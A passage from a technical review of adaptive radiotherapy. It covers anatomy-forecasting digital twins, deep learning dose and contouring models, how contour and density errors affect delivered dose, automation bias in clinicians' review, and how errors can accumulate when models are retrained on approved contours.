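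Clinicians can at least see these trade-offs when they review the plan, which they can do as they would for any other. The agent changes only the priorities, while ordinary software optimises the plan and calculates its dose. If the agent performs badly, the plan will probably be mediocre, but its dose will still be calculated correctly. Replanning is therefore a relatively safe use for a patient-specific model, provided that the contours are right. Madondo and colleagues present their method mainly as a tool for offline replanning, and they acknowledge that their simulated changes leave out weight loss and changes in healthy tissue.

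### Planning for anatomy that has not appeared yet

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a physical system, kept up to date with new data from that system. In adaptive radiotherapy, it forecasts how a patient's anatomy might look on later days so that plans can be prepared in advance. The digital twins described here apply changes seen in earlier patients to the new patient's planning CT. This produces predicted scans, contours and plans specific to that patient, without training a network on the patient's own scans.

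Chang, Akkineni and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Adaptive Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy*, tested replanning from forecasts of a patient's anatomy, for proton treatment of prostate cancer with an extra dose to the visible tumour. They had scans from 43 men and tested the method on five of them, using the two daily scans per man that differed most from his planning CT. For each man, software picked the nine most similar earlier patients and used their daily scans to make 45 forecasts. Reoptimisation took 5.5 minutes on average and reached a quality score of 157.2 when it started from the plan for the best-matching forecast, compared with 19.8 minutes and 153.8 when it started from the man's ordinary plan.

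The difference in time overstates the benefit. When the researchers stopped reoptimising the ordinary plans after about six minutes, the average score was 151.3, so the other 14 minutes added only 2.5 points. The digital twin plans also allowed for positioning errors of 1.5 mm, while the ordinary plans allowed for 5 mm in most directions. A smaller allowance makes it easier to spare the bladder and rectum, regardless of how good the forecast is.

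Head and neck cancer is a harder test because the anatomy keeps changing over six or seven weeks. Wu, Sanford and colleagues (2026) report in *An Uncertainty-Guided Digital Twin Framework for Online Adaptive Proton Therapy* that 59 of 88 such patients at their hospital needed at least one new plan. A median of nine days passed between the scan that prompted a replan and the first treatment with it. They used 302 changes observed in these 88 patients to make forecasts for ten of them, excluding each patient's own changes from that patient's forecast.

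For each forecast, the software works in three steps:

φ₁ = R(B, P)

φ₂ = R(Q warped by φ₁, P warped by φ₁)

forecast = B warped by φ₂

B is the new patient's planning CT, P is an earlier patient's planning CT, and Q is a CT of that earlier patient from later in treatment. R(F, M) is the deformation that makes scan M match scan F. The first step fits the earlier patient's scans to the new patient's body, the second measures how the earlier patient changed, and the third applies that change to the new patient. The same deformation also transfers the contours. This produced about 284 forecasts per patient.

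These forecasts also determine the safety margin, which in each of six directions is one standard deviation of the forecast positions of the target's surface (1.1 to 3.0 mm). If the positions follow a normal distribution, about one forecast in six lies beyond the margin in a given direction. Reoptimising on the day's scan should correct for most of that change, but Wu and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the margins are large enough.

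The CT that had led to each patient's real replan stood in for the treatment-day scan. D98% is the dose that at least 98% of the high-dose target receives, given here as a percentage of the prescription. On the real anatomy, the plans for the best-matching forecasts gave an average D98% of 88.3%, with 73.7% in one patient. The average for a poorly matching forecast was 85.5%. These plans would have been unsafe to deliver, although the best forecasts looked very similar to the day's scan. In four of the ten patients, the plan for the poorer match kept more of the target dose, so similarity between images is a weak guide to which plan will work.

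Reoptimising on the day's scan raised D98% to 98.3% and 98.2%, compared with 98.5% for the doctor-approved replans. The maximum spinal cord dose averaged almost 7 Gy higher than in the approved replans, but stayed under the 45 Gy limit in every patient. Recalculating the dose on the day's scan therefore reveals a bad forecast before treatment, and its main drawback is the time it takes.

It is unclear how much the forecasts helped. Wu and colleagues did not try reoptimising the patient's original plan, and they gave no reoptimisation times. They also took the optimisation goals from the approved replan, which a planner had made after seeing the day's anatomy. In practice, nobody would have those goals in advance. The test relied on a diagnostic-quality CT and contours that a doctor had drawn without a patient waiting.

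### General models that take the patient as input

The planning agent in *One-for-All*, from July 2026, uses the same weights for every patient. It receives the day's CBCT and the patient's planning CT, contours and planned dose, and can produce a synthetic CT, new contours and a predicted dose in about two minutes. A language model selects the steps needed for a clinician's request. The system's developers used 814 treatment courses from one hospital, 70% of them for training.

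Physicists rated 93% to 99% of the agent's X-ray results as acceptable, depending on the part of the body, and 94% to 96% of its proton results. "Acceptable" included plans worse than a full manual replan. About 48% to 72% of the X-ray results were roughly as good as manual planning or better. The agent predicts only a dose distribution, so staff would still need planning software to work out beam settings that would deliver it. Its performance dropped substantially on poor CBCT scans, and no patient received any of its plans.

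The dose engine in *Feasibility of a General-Purpose Deep Learning Dose Engine* (Zhao, Tam and colleagues, 2026) calculates the dose in every voxel from a CT scan and the shape of each beam opening. Zhao and colleagues developed it with scans from 120 patients and tested it on 60 stored plans from six parts of the body, using only one X-ray energy. On average, it agreed with the clinic's planning software at 98.9% of points, to within roughly 3% in dose or 2 mm in position. In the worst lung plan, it agreed at 93.2%. The largest errors were near the skin, around surgical clips and where tumour meets lung. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the engine as a second check on a plan's dose, but because it was trained on planning software's calculations, it could repeat that software's errors.

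Dose calculation probably has the least to gain from a separate model for each patient, because the physics is the same in everyone and the CT already describes the patient. Predicting which dose distribution a clinic would choose probably has more to gain, because the choice depends on priorities set for the individual. Madondo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Maniscalco and colleagues that applied Chun's deliberate overfitting to this task. Measuring the delivered dose may also benefit. Proton pulses produce faint sound waves that can be recorded and used to map the dose, but the detectors cover only some angles, which distorts the map. Lang, Jiang and colleagues developed a patient-specific network to improve these maps in *Patient-specific deep learning for 3D protoacoustic image reconstruction and dose verification* (2024), because a model trained on a limited number of other patients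 had worked less well for individuals.

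## How a wrong contour or image becomes a wrong dose

The optimiser uses only the contours to locate the tumour and shape the dose. If a contour leaves out a strip of tumour 8 mm wide and the safety margin is 5 mm, the outer 3 mm of the tumour may get too little dose, because the dose starts to fall steeply at the edge of the PTV. If the rectum contour leaves out part of the rectum, nothing in the optimisation limits the dose to that part. If an organ is drawn too large, the optimiser may spare tissue that belongs to the target.

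The plan report doesn't show the effect of a wrong contour, because the software calculates coverage on the same contours it used for optimisation. A plan that misses part of the tumour can therefore still appear to meet every goal. To measure the effect, researchers optimise a plan on uncorrected contours and then score it on contours that a clinician drew or corrected. They do this on stored scans, so no patient receives the uncorrected plan.

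### When nobody corrects the contour

*Online adaptive radiotherapy for bladder cancer using a simultaneous integrated boost* (Azzarouali, Goudschaal and colleagues, 2023) followed 15 patients through 300 live sessions on Ethos. The bladder and nearby lymph nodes received 40 Gy, and the tumour, or the scar left after its removal, received 15 Gy more. Registration supplied the tumour contour, as is usual on Ethos, rather than a patient-specific network. Staff corrected this contour in 67% of sessions, and 96% of the corrections made it larger. The median Dice score between the corrected and uncorrected versions was 0.70.

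The researchers later reran sessions from the last ten patients in a test copy of the software, leaving out the corrections to the tumour contour. Correcting the contour had increased the share of the tumour's CTV that received at least 95% of its prescribed dose by a median of 1%, compared with 19% for the PTV. Most of this difference comes from the margins, because the CTV extended 5 mm beyond the tumour and the PTV another 5 mm beyond that.

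However, that second 5 mm allows for movement, and a contour error uses some of it up. Azzarouali and colleagues calculated the dose on the scan from the start of each session, before the bladder had filled further. The 1% gain may therefore understate how much the corrections protected the dose to the tumour by the time the beam was on.

*Prospects for daily online adaptive radiotherapy for cervical cancer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison for 265 Ethos sessions in ten women. In the five treated after surgery, the adapted plan gave the full prescribed dose to 99.98% of the vaginal CTV with corrected contours and to 97.1% with uncorrected ones. The scheduled plan covered 96.9%, so leaving the contours uncorrected removed nearly all of the gain in coverage. In the other five women, the adapted plan based on uncorrected contours covered the PTV around the cervix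 slightly less well than the scheduled plan (93.0% against 94.2%).

Skipping the corrections roughly halved the time from scan to plan choice, from 14½ to just under 8 minutes in women treated after surgery and from 18 to 8½ minutes in the other women. The uncorrected plans also gave less dose to the bladder than the scheduled plans. Zhang and colleagues considered the automatic contours clinically acceptable, but their own coverage figures are a good reason to correct the target.

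### How much error a margin can absorb

Hospitals commonly set the PTV margin with a formula from van Herk and colleagues:

margin = 2.5Σ + 0.7σ

Both terms come from measuring errors in many patients over many sessions. A patient's systematic error is their average error over all sessions, the part that stays the same from day to day. Σ is the standard deviation of these averages across patients. The random error is the daily variation around a patient's own average, and σ is its typical standard deviation.

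The formula is designed to give every part of the CTV at least 95% of the prescribed dose over the whole course in 90% of patients, so one patient in ten may fall short even if the hospital has measured both terms correctly. Σ has the larger coefficient because, as *Markerless dynamic tumor tracking (MDTT) radiotherapy using diaphragm as a surrogate* explains, a systematic error shifts the whole dose distribution away from the target, while random errors only blur it. A constant shift underdoses the same strip of tumour at every session.

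If Σ is 1.5 mm and σ is 2 mm, the margin is 2.5 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.2 mm. An independent contour error with a standard deviation of 2 mm combines with one of these as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the contour error varies at random from day to day, σ becomes √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 mm and the margin rises to 5.7 mm. If each patient's contour error is the same every day, Σ becomes √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 mm and the margin rises to 7.7 mm. The repeated error adds about four times as much margin as the random one.

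The 0.7σ term simplifies a longer expression, which *Reducing the margin in prostate radiotherapy* gives as 1.64 × (√(σ² + σ_p²) − σ_p). σ_p describes how gradually the dose falls at the beam's edge and is usually 3.2 mm. The longer expression gives margins of 4.7, 5.5 and 7.2 mm for the same three cases, so a repeated error still adds much more to the margin than a random one.

### Errors that repeat, and short courses

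Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel over a long course. In five sessions, they have little chance to do so. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy*, an analysis of a randomised trial called HOPE, uses a correction for a course of N fractions:

Σ_eff² = Σ² + σ²/N

σ_eff² = σ² × (1 − 1/N)

The average of N random errors is rarely zero, and it acts like a systematic error. The correction moves the variance of this average from σ to Σ. The table applies the correction to the same example, with margins in mm.

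| Length of course | No contour error | 2 mm error, random each day | 2 mm error, same every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| 25 fractions | 5.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| 5 fractions | 5.6 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

A contour error that varies randomly from day to day adds about half a millimetre to the margin in a very long course, and about one millimetre over five fractions. An error that repeats every day still requires a larger margin, but the difference between the two is smaller over five fractions.

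In conventional treatment, an oncologist draws the target once, so any mistake affects every fraction in the same way. Redrawing it each day could turn some of that systematic error into random error, but a patient-specific model may undo this benefit. If the planning contour leaves out the lower end of a tumour, a model tuned on it learns to do the same every day. Even when the planning contour is right, an anatomical feature that causes the model to make an error on Monday may well cause the same error on Tuesday. If a clinician approves Monday's contour without correcting the error and the hospital retrains the model on it, the new model may learn the error.

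Training on a patient's own contours makes a model more likely to reproduce errors in those contours, though population models and deformable registration can also repeat mistakes. For one patient in *Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models*, the network that received the fraction 1 contour as an extra input left out the lower end of the tumour in all four later sessions, possibly because the contrast there was poor. The fine-tuned models followed this patient's tumour closely. The study's main accuracy scores don't record the direction of an error, so they can't show how often errors repeated like this.

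The margin formula has two weaknesses when the error comes from a contour. It assumes that the target shifts as a whole, as *The Effects of the Shape and Size of the Clinical Target Volume* points out, but a contour is often wrong on only one side. It also measures the spread of errors between patients, so it ignores any bias that all patients share. If software draws every tumour 2 mm too small, the standard deviation does not change. The bladder study suggests that such a bias is realistic, since staff enlarged the tumour contour in nearly two-thirds of sessions and rarely made it smaller.

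### Tumour coverage with patient-specific models

Kensen and colleagues tested whether a normal margin could make up for their models' errors. For the ten test patients, they expanded each uncorrected GTV contour into a PTV and measured how much of the tumour lay inside it on a second MRI, taken after treatment. They averaged the result over each patient's sessions. The table gives the coverage that at least 90% of patients reached with a margin of 5 mm, or 2.5 mm to the left and right.

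| Source of the contour | Tumour inside the PTV |
|---|---|
| Population model | 17% |
| Earlier contour as an extra input | 47% |
| Tuned on fraction 1 | 80% |
| Tuned on all earlier fractions | 85% |
| Drawn by hand | 92% |

Even the hand-drawn contours reached only 92%, partly because the tumour moved between the two scans. The best patient-specific model was seven percentage points lower, and the population model was 75 lower. These figures are volumes inside a boundary, not calculated doses. Tissue just outside a PTV still receives a substantial dose, so the loss of dose would be smaller than the table suggests. However, averaging over sessions hides the worst days, and with ten patients the 90% level depends on one or two of them.

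The result supports tuning, but not using the tuned contours without correction. Accepting the best model's contours unchanged would have left about 15% of the tumour outside the PTV in some patients.

### Why Dice predicts dose poorly

A contour error matters most where the dose changes steeply, which the Dice score does not measure. *Review and recommendations on deformable image registration uncertainties for radiotherapy applications* (Nenoff, Amstutz and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of an error by multiplying its size in millimetres by the change in dose per millimetre. In the middle of a target, where the dose changes by about 1% per mm, a 5 mm error changes the local dose by 5%. In an organ in the beam's path, where the gradient may be 10% per mm, the same error changes it by 50%. At the target's edge, where the gradient is 25% per mm, the product is 125%, which is too high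 to take literally because the dose falls that steeply for only a few millimetres.

In *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring*, Marquez, Wooten and colleagues (2024) compared 4,995 automatic contours of organs at risk with the versions used for treatment in 287 head and neck patients. Dice accounted for only 9% of the variation in maximum dose error (R² = 0.09). More than half of the pairs had no dose difference, mostly because clinicians had used the automatic contour unchanged. But excluding pairs whose doses differed by less than 1 Gy did not strengthen the relationship.

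In one patient, the automatic brain contour had a Dice score of 0.99, but its maximum dose differed from that of the corrected contour by 8 Gy because the automatic contour extended slightly too far at the bottom, into a region of higher dose. In another patient, the contour of the cochlea, part of the inner ear, scored only 0.61, but the maximum dose differed by 0.31 Gy because both contours lay in a region of low dose.

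Distance from the target was more informative than Dice. Of the organs whose relevant dose differed by at least 2 Gy, 97% lay within 2.5 cm of the PTV. In a second group of 91 patients from four other institutions, only 60% did, so distance is not a dependable rule either. Dice still has some value because large dose differences became less common as overlap improved.

Marquez and colleagues laid the dose from each treated plan over both contours. This comparison shows how wrong an organ's calculated dose would be with an uncorrected contour, but not how the plan would have changed if the optimiser had used that contour. *Dosimetric impact of deep learning-based CT auto-segmentation on radiation therapy treatment planning* (Kawula, Purice and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect on the plan. For each of 11 men with prostate cancer, the researchers optimised one plan on a population network's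 contours and another on manual contours, then measured the dose from both plans on the manual contours. Doses to the prostate were close in ten men and clearly different in one. The researchers found no strong correlation between Dice and any dose measure, but a moderate correlation would have been hard to detect with only 11 men, whose prostate Dice scores all lay between 0.82 and 0.92.

The relationship between contour overlap and dose may be stronger for targets, because the optimiser shapes the high-dose region to the target contour. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy*, a 2025 study on stored scans, found a correlation of 0.63 between PTV overlap and changes in how closely the dose fitted the target. This correlation is useful but too weak to predict the result for an individual patient.

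How much a contour error affects the dose also depends on the margin. In the cervical cancer study, the uncorrected contours were worse for the uterus than for the vagina, with an average Dice of 0.76 against 0.81. But leaving them uncorrected reduced CTV coverage by only 0.65 percentage points for the uterus, which had a 10 mm margin, compared with 2.85 for the vagina, which had a 5 mm margin. A Dice threshold taken from older practice, which used wider margins, may therefore be too lenient for a clinic that adapts daily.

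### Wrong densities, and why protons are more sensitive

An error in the synthetic CT can spoil a plan even when every contour is right. The software uses the densities in that image to calculate how far radiation penetrates. If the densities are too high, it overestimates how much the tissue weakens the beam, and the optimiser wrongly compensates. The plan report again looks normal because it uses the same image.

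X-ray dose falls gradually with depth, by a few percent per centimetre. A proton beam deposits much of its energy in a peak near the end of its path and almost none beyond it. If a synthetic CT is 20 HU too high throughout the soft tissue, roughly a 2% error in density, 15 cm of tissue is treated as 3 mm deeper than it is. An X-ray dose would change by one or two percent, but a proton beam would stop about 3 mm from its planned position. Part of the target's edge could then get almost no dose from that beam, or an organ behind the target could get nearly the full dose.

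Synthetic CTs are usually scored by their average absolute error in HU, which doesn't separate harmless errors from harmful ones because it ignores their sign. For those made from MRI, Nenoff's review cites averages of 76 HU for the head and liver and 42 HU for the pelvis. If the HU values are too high in some voxels and too low in others, the errors largely cancel along the beam's path. A smaller error that has the same sign all along the path adds up, and a model tuned to one patient could repeat it at every fraction.

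Oud, Breedveld and colleagues (2025), in *A planning approach for online adaptive proton therapy*, measured how wrong densities affected the dose in 23 people with head and neck cancer. The density errors came from CBCT scans, but errors in a network's synthetic CT affect the dose in the same way. Each patient had a CBCT and a diagnostic-quality CT about three minutes apart, without leaving the couch. The researchers planned on the CBCT and recalculated the dose on the CT.

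Proton plans normally allow for a 3% error in how far the beam travels. With that allowance, 90% of patients had at least 89.6% of the lower-dose target adequately covered, even in the worst combination of small errors that the researchers modelled. A 10% allowance raised this to 96.4%. The wider allowance irradiates more healthy tissue, but it kept about two-thirds of the reduction in dry-mouth risk that daily planning on the better CT would have brought. A hospital could also use a wider allowance to protect patients from a synthetic CT's errors, if it knew how large those errors might be.

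On Ethos, one registration error can affect both the contour and the image, because the same registration transfers the target contour and warps the planning CT into a synthetic CT. Patients in the bladder study had small markers injected around the tumour, and staff could see these markers on the daily CBCT. In a sample of 40 sessions, registration placed the markers a median of 7.8 mm from their true position. A clinician who looks only at the synthetic CT may therefore see a contour that fits the image well, although both are in the wrong place.

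### Uncorrected contours compared with no adaptation

An adapted plan with an imperfect contour may still be better than a plan made for the patient's earlier anatomy. Nenoff, Buti and colleagues tested this in *Integrating Structure Propagation Uncertainties in the Optimization of Online Adaptive Proton Therapy* (2022), using stored scans of 16 patients with pancreatic, liver or head and neck cancer. They made proton plans on uncorrected contours from three registration programs, then scored the plans on contours that physicians had drawn. The score adds up how far a plan falls short of each clinical goal, so lower is better.

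In head and neck patients, the original plan scored 115 points worse on average than a plan made on the physicians' contours. Plans adapted on uncorrected contours scored 15 to 34 points worse, depending on the registration program. The gap also narrowed for the pancreas, from 54 points to between 19 and 39, and for the liver, from 33 to between 17 and 27. Combining the three sets of contours, so that the optimiser gave less weight to voxels on which they disagreed, reduced the head and neck gap to as little as 5 points but did not help in the abdomen.

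The worst results for adapted plans in the liver all came from one session. All three contouring programs had labelled part of the target as stomach, so the optimiser spared it, and the original plan covered the tumour better than the adapted plans did. Comparing the programs' contours would not have revealed the error, because all three had made the same mistake. The other contours in the study were all reasonable, so the averages don't show the effect of a gross error. Nenoff and colleagues recommend at least a quick plausibility check of every contour.

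*Dosimetric comparison of autocontouring techniques for online adaptive proton therapy* (Smolders, Choulilitsa and colleagues, 2023) included patient-specific networks in a similar test on 73 stored scans from ten people with lung or head and neck cancer. When a physician drew the target and software drew only the organs at risk, the dose to an organ usually changed by less than 5% of the prescription. Rough contours were often good enough. Simply shifting and rotating the planning contours gave a median Dice of only 0.69 for the oesophagus, but the typical dose difference was 3.6%. In the salivary glands near the ear, however, differences sometimes exceeded 20%, partly because these glands lie close to the target.

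When software also drew the target, the dose difference exceeded 5% in most cases, but coverage was still better than without adaptation. Registration gave the best results, so patient-specific training had no advantage in dose here.

These proton results look better than those from the cervical cancer study, where adapting on uncorrected contours barely improved target coverage. One likely reason is that the original proton plans had deteriorated more. The head and neck patients in the Nenoff study had lost weight over several weeks, and proton dose is sensitive to such changes. The women with cervical cancer received X-rays, and their scheduled plans still covered most of the target after a couch shift. An uncorrected contour is therefore most likely to be worth using when the old plan no longer fits the patient's anatomy.

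If staff have time for only a few corrections, the dose studies suggest starting with the target and the organs beside it. In a study of 35 patients with pancreatic cancer, described in Nenoff's review, most sessions needed either no correction or correction only in the region closest to the target.

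## What clinicians' review catches, and what the model then learns from it

Unlike the plans in many of the dose studies, a plan for treatment is based on contours that a clinician has reviewed. Experiments suggest that this review removes only some of the errors, so the choice of model still matters. One likely reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept or under-correct what a machine proposes. With a patient-specific model, the errors that remain can affect later sessions, because the contours a clinician approves in one session may be used to train the model that proposes contours for the next.

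### Thirteen physicians correct the same bladder targets

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, tested clinicians' review directly at a hospital in Essen, Germany. They screened 213 Ethos sessions of people with bladder cancer and chose ten in which two registration algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm over part of the CTV's surface. This gave them 13 stretches of surface to study, each near a landmark such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. They lined up the landmarks to copy the approved contour from each session's first CBCT to its second, and used the copy as the correct answer.

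Thirteen physicians then corrected the target on the second scan, with the first scan and its approved target displayed alongside, much as in a live session. Each case had three starting contours, two from deformable algorithms and one from a plain copy. The physicians saw one version at a time, in three sittings over three months, and did not know which method had produced it. They had up to 100 minutes for ten cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the result.

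In 151 of 169 comparisons between the two deformable algorithms (89%), the contour that started worse was still worse after physicians corrected it. They made the larger change to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they did not move it far enough. On average, about 70% of the starting error remained. The best physician left 43% of it, and the worst slightly increased it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than their junior colleagues, and experience beyond four years brought no further improvement.

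Combining the physicians' corrections helped little. When Guberina and colleagues merged all 13 corrected versions into a consensus contour, 62% of the error remained, which was not significantly different from the average for individual physicians. Merging cancels errors that lie in different directions, but these physicians had all started from the same incorrect contour and corrected it too little, leaving errors in the same direction.

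The researchers also compared the two algorithms' contours on the rest of the target's surface, where they had no landmarks to establish the correct answer. The contours lay a median of 1.8 mm apart, and about 75% of the gap remained after correction. This estimate does not depend on the reference contour being right, and it covers ordinary disagreements as well as the large ones chosen for the test.

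To measure the effect on dose, the researchers looked at the 13 strips of true target that lay outside the contour from the algorithm that was usually worse. The strips were small, typically 1.4% of the target. The researchers counted a strip as underdosed if its equivalent uniform dose, an average that gives great weight to the coldest spots, was below 95% of the prescription. With a 3 mm margin, five strips (38%) were underdosed before correction. With the physicians' consensus contour, three (23%) were underdosed at a 3 mm margin, two (15%) at 5 mm and one (8%) at 7 mm.

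The 70% figure comes from one hospital and from places where the algorithms disagreed badly. The starting contours came from registration methods, and the errors of patient-specific networks may be easier or harder to spot. Guberina and colleagues say the physicians corrected so little because of automation bias, but poor visibility could produce similar numbers. The edge of a bladder CTV is partly a matter of judgement and often faint on CBCT, and a physician who cannot see where the contour belongs has little reason to move it. A comparison group that drew the target from scratch would have helped to separate the two explanations.

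### When doctors agree with each other but not with the reference

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, compared manual contours with corrected model contours, though on planning CTs and not in adaptive sessions. Two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, contoured prostates by hand. Two months later, they corrected contours that a commercial population model had drawn on the same scans. Agreement between the two oncologists' CTVs rose from a Dice score of 0.78 with manual contouring to 0.89 with the software.

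They also moved further from the reference, a consensus contour by two prostate oncologists and a radiologist. The table gives average CTV results for 25 patients.

| CTV contour | Dice against the reference | HD95 in mm |
|---|---|---|
| Software, uncorrected | 0.74 | 9.7 |
| First oncologist, by hand | 0.85 | 5.8 |
| First oncologist, correcting the software | 0.81 | 8.3 |
| Second oncologist, by hand | 0.83 | 5.4 |
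| Second oncologist, correcting the software | 0.80 | 11.8 |

Correction improved the overlap, but not to the level each doctor reached alone. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, corrected contours were mostly as good as or better than manual ones. The shortfall was therefore mainly in structures whose edges are hard to see, including the target.

Arjmandi and colleagues offer automation bias as one explanation. Another is that an experienced doctor may see that a contour is slightly off but deliberately leave it, judging that the error will not affect the dose. The researchers suggest interviewing doctors after contouring to tell the two apart.

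Their dose results do not show whether such a judgement would have been right. When they made a new plan for each set of contours, every plan met the hospital's goals, but they seem to have scored each plan on the contours it was made for, which would hide the effect of a wrong contour. They also recalculated a plan made for the reference contour on the other contours. In the middle of the prostate, the software-based contours were too small and the manual ones were too large. The software-based contours therefore sometimes scored better, because tissue that a contour leaves out does not count against its coverage.

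Other evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Validation of Varian's SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm for clinical application* (2015) reported that oncologists' contours overlapped more with a registered contour when they edited it than when they drew one from scratch, and suggested a bias towards approval. *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis* (2022) found no such effect when four oncologists judged edited automatic contours and manual ones of the same structures. They accepted only the edited version in eight of 96 cases and only the manual version in four, a difference that chance could explain. Acceptance is a coarser test than measuring a contour's distance from a reference, though, because a contour 3 mm off may still look acceptable.

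Records from routine planning show how often staff leave automatic contours unedited, but not whether they were right to do so. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* covers 1,255 patients and about 40 staff over 18 months. The share of organ contours that staff left unedited rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, while the similarity between automatic and approved contours stayed level. Staff may have learned which differences were too small to matter, or they may have become less attentive. The audit cannot distinguish these explanations because it compared the automatic contours only with the approved ones.

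Reviewers mostly see good contours. In *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026), the first reviewer judged that 80% of 396 automatic contour sets needed minor edits or none, and 3.5% needed major ones. A reviewer who sees so few bad contours may come to expect good ones.

### Errors that plan review misses

Physicists also check plans. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether they find what a doctor has overlooked. The study used 20 prostate plans from a prototype that contours and plans automatically once a user has typed in the prescription and the margins. These were ordinary plans made before treatment, not adaptive ones. In four of them, the researchers deliberately entered a margin of 3 mm all round instead of the hospital's standard of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm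 elsewhere.

Five physicists reviewed the plans without knowing what the test was about. Two never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also objected to the margins in many correct plans. Their specificity, the share of correct plans they passed without such an objection, was 63%, 31% and 13%. An objection from the last physicist would give almost no information about whether a plan was wrong. The physicists' experience ranged from three months to ten years and made no visible difference.

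Court and colleagues also tried two aids, but neither reduced the false alarms. They put the words "standard margin" or "non-standard margin" in the names of some PTVs, and later added an outline 5 mm outside the CTV for comparison. Physicists who measured the margin by hand found it difficult in three dimensions. Those who redrew it in their own planning software got a slightly different shape even when the original was correct, because programs expand contours differently. Prescriptions were easier to check because a prescription is a number that physicists can compare with a protocol. They caught most of the prescription errors and raised no false alarms.

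The plans met their coverage goals when measured on the wrong PTVs. The median dose reaching at least 98% of the prostate PTV was 59.0 Gy on the wrong PTVs, above the goal of 57 Gy, and 56.2 Gy on the correct ones, below it. A reviewer would have less time to find such an error in an adaptive session. After the test, the participants thought that default margins and an alert at entry would work better than asking reviewers to look harder.

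The reviewer's training also matters. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues planted errors at several steps of an automated process. Nobody found the errors at the step for uploading and approving contours, where the people doing the work had no training in checking contours. Nealon and colleagues concluded that a radiation oncologist must review the final contours and the dose.

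### How an error can build up from day to day

With a population model, an error missed in review affects that day's dose but not later contours. With daily retraining, the hospital treats the approved contour as correct and trains the next model on it, so the model learns both the clinician's corrections and any errors the clinician missed. If the model makes a similar error the next day, that error adds to the one it learned.

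A toy case shows how far this could go. It is an illustration with made-up errors, not a measurement. Suppose that the model learns exactly the last approved contour and each day adds 1 mm of error in the same direction, for example by drawing the lower edge of a tumour too high. Suppose also that the clinician always leaves 70% of the error, the average in Guberina's experiment. If e_n is the error in the approved contour on day n, then

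e_n = 0.7 × (e_{n−1} + 1), with e_0 = 0.

| Day | Error in the model's contour (mm) | Error in the approved contour (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Much later | 3.3 | 2.3 |

If the model did not learn, the approved error would stay at 0.7 mm. With learning, it reaches 1.9 mm by day five and approaches 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) = 2.3 mm, the point at which the clinician removes 1 mm a day, as much as the model adds. If the clinician left 43% of the error, as the best physician in Essen did, the approved error would level off at about 0.8 mm. If the clinician corrected nothing, it would grow by 1 mm a day without limit.

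Each assumption could be wrong. A network may learn only part of the error in its last training contour. Clinicians may correct large errors more thoroughly than small ones, which would slow the growth. The physicians in Essen showed little sign of this, but few would ignore a contour visibly in the wrong organ. The 70% comes from registered contours, and a tuned network's errors may look different.

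The most important assumption is the direction of the new error. If it points a different way each day, the errors largely cancel over the course of treatment. With a random direction along one line and a standard deviation of 1 mm for the new error, the average approved error over 25 sessions is typically about 0.4 mm, compared with 2.1 mm when the direction never changes. Learning still increases the average error in the random case, because each day's error carries over into the next. Without learning, the average would typically be about 0.1 mm.

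Errors in a constant direction do occur in practice. The corrected prostate contours in Arjmandi's study were too small in the same region, and staff in the Ethos bladder study almost always corrected the tumour contour outwards. An error in a constant direction also uses up more of the safety margin than one whose direction varies.

### Why stored scans would not reveal it

Most researchers who updated a model after each fraction trained it on contours that it had not influenced. The therapists in *Incorporating patient-specific information for the development of rectal tumor auto-segmentation models* drew their reference contours separately, without a model. Hwang and colleagues used contours that physicians had approved during Ethos sessions, before the patient-specific model existed. Those contours may contain errors left over from registration, but none from the model under test. Because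 each update in such studies uses new, independent contours, good results after five fractions are weak evidence of what would happen if clinicians started from the model's own proposals.

In *Feasibility study of adaptive radiotherapy for esophageal cancer using artificial intelligence autosegmentation*, a specialist contoured the first three MR-linac scans by hand for each of nine patients. The model then proposed contours, the specialist corrected them, and the corrected contours were added to the training data. This cycle was repeated five times per patient. The patients' actual treatment used simpler plans that adjusted only for position. Correction took about four minutes on average, and the Dice score for every structure rose above 0.95 by the end.

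That rise is encouraging and doesn't fit the toy case, in which the clinician's daily correction grows from 0.3 to nearly 1 mm. The model probably improved, but the score would also rise if the specialist had begun to correct less. The same doubt applies to *RootPainter3D*, a 2021 test in which a network learned continually from one physician's corrections to heart contours on a series of patients. Contouring time fell, and one measure of success was the overlap between proposed and corrected contours.

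*Data Feedback Loops*, a theoretical study from 2022, describes a model that is retrained on a growing dataset. Each round adds some examples labelled by humans and some labelled by the model itself. Retraining made classifiers more accurate overall but also more biased. In adaptive radiotherapy, each approved contour is partly the clinician's work and partly the model's, so human and machine labels are not separate.

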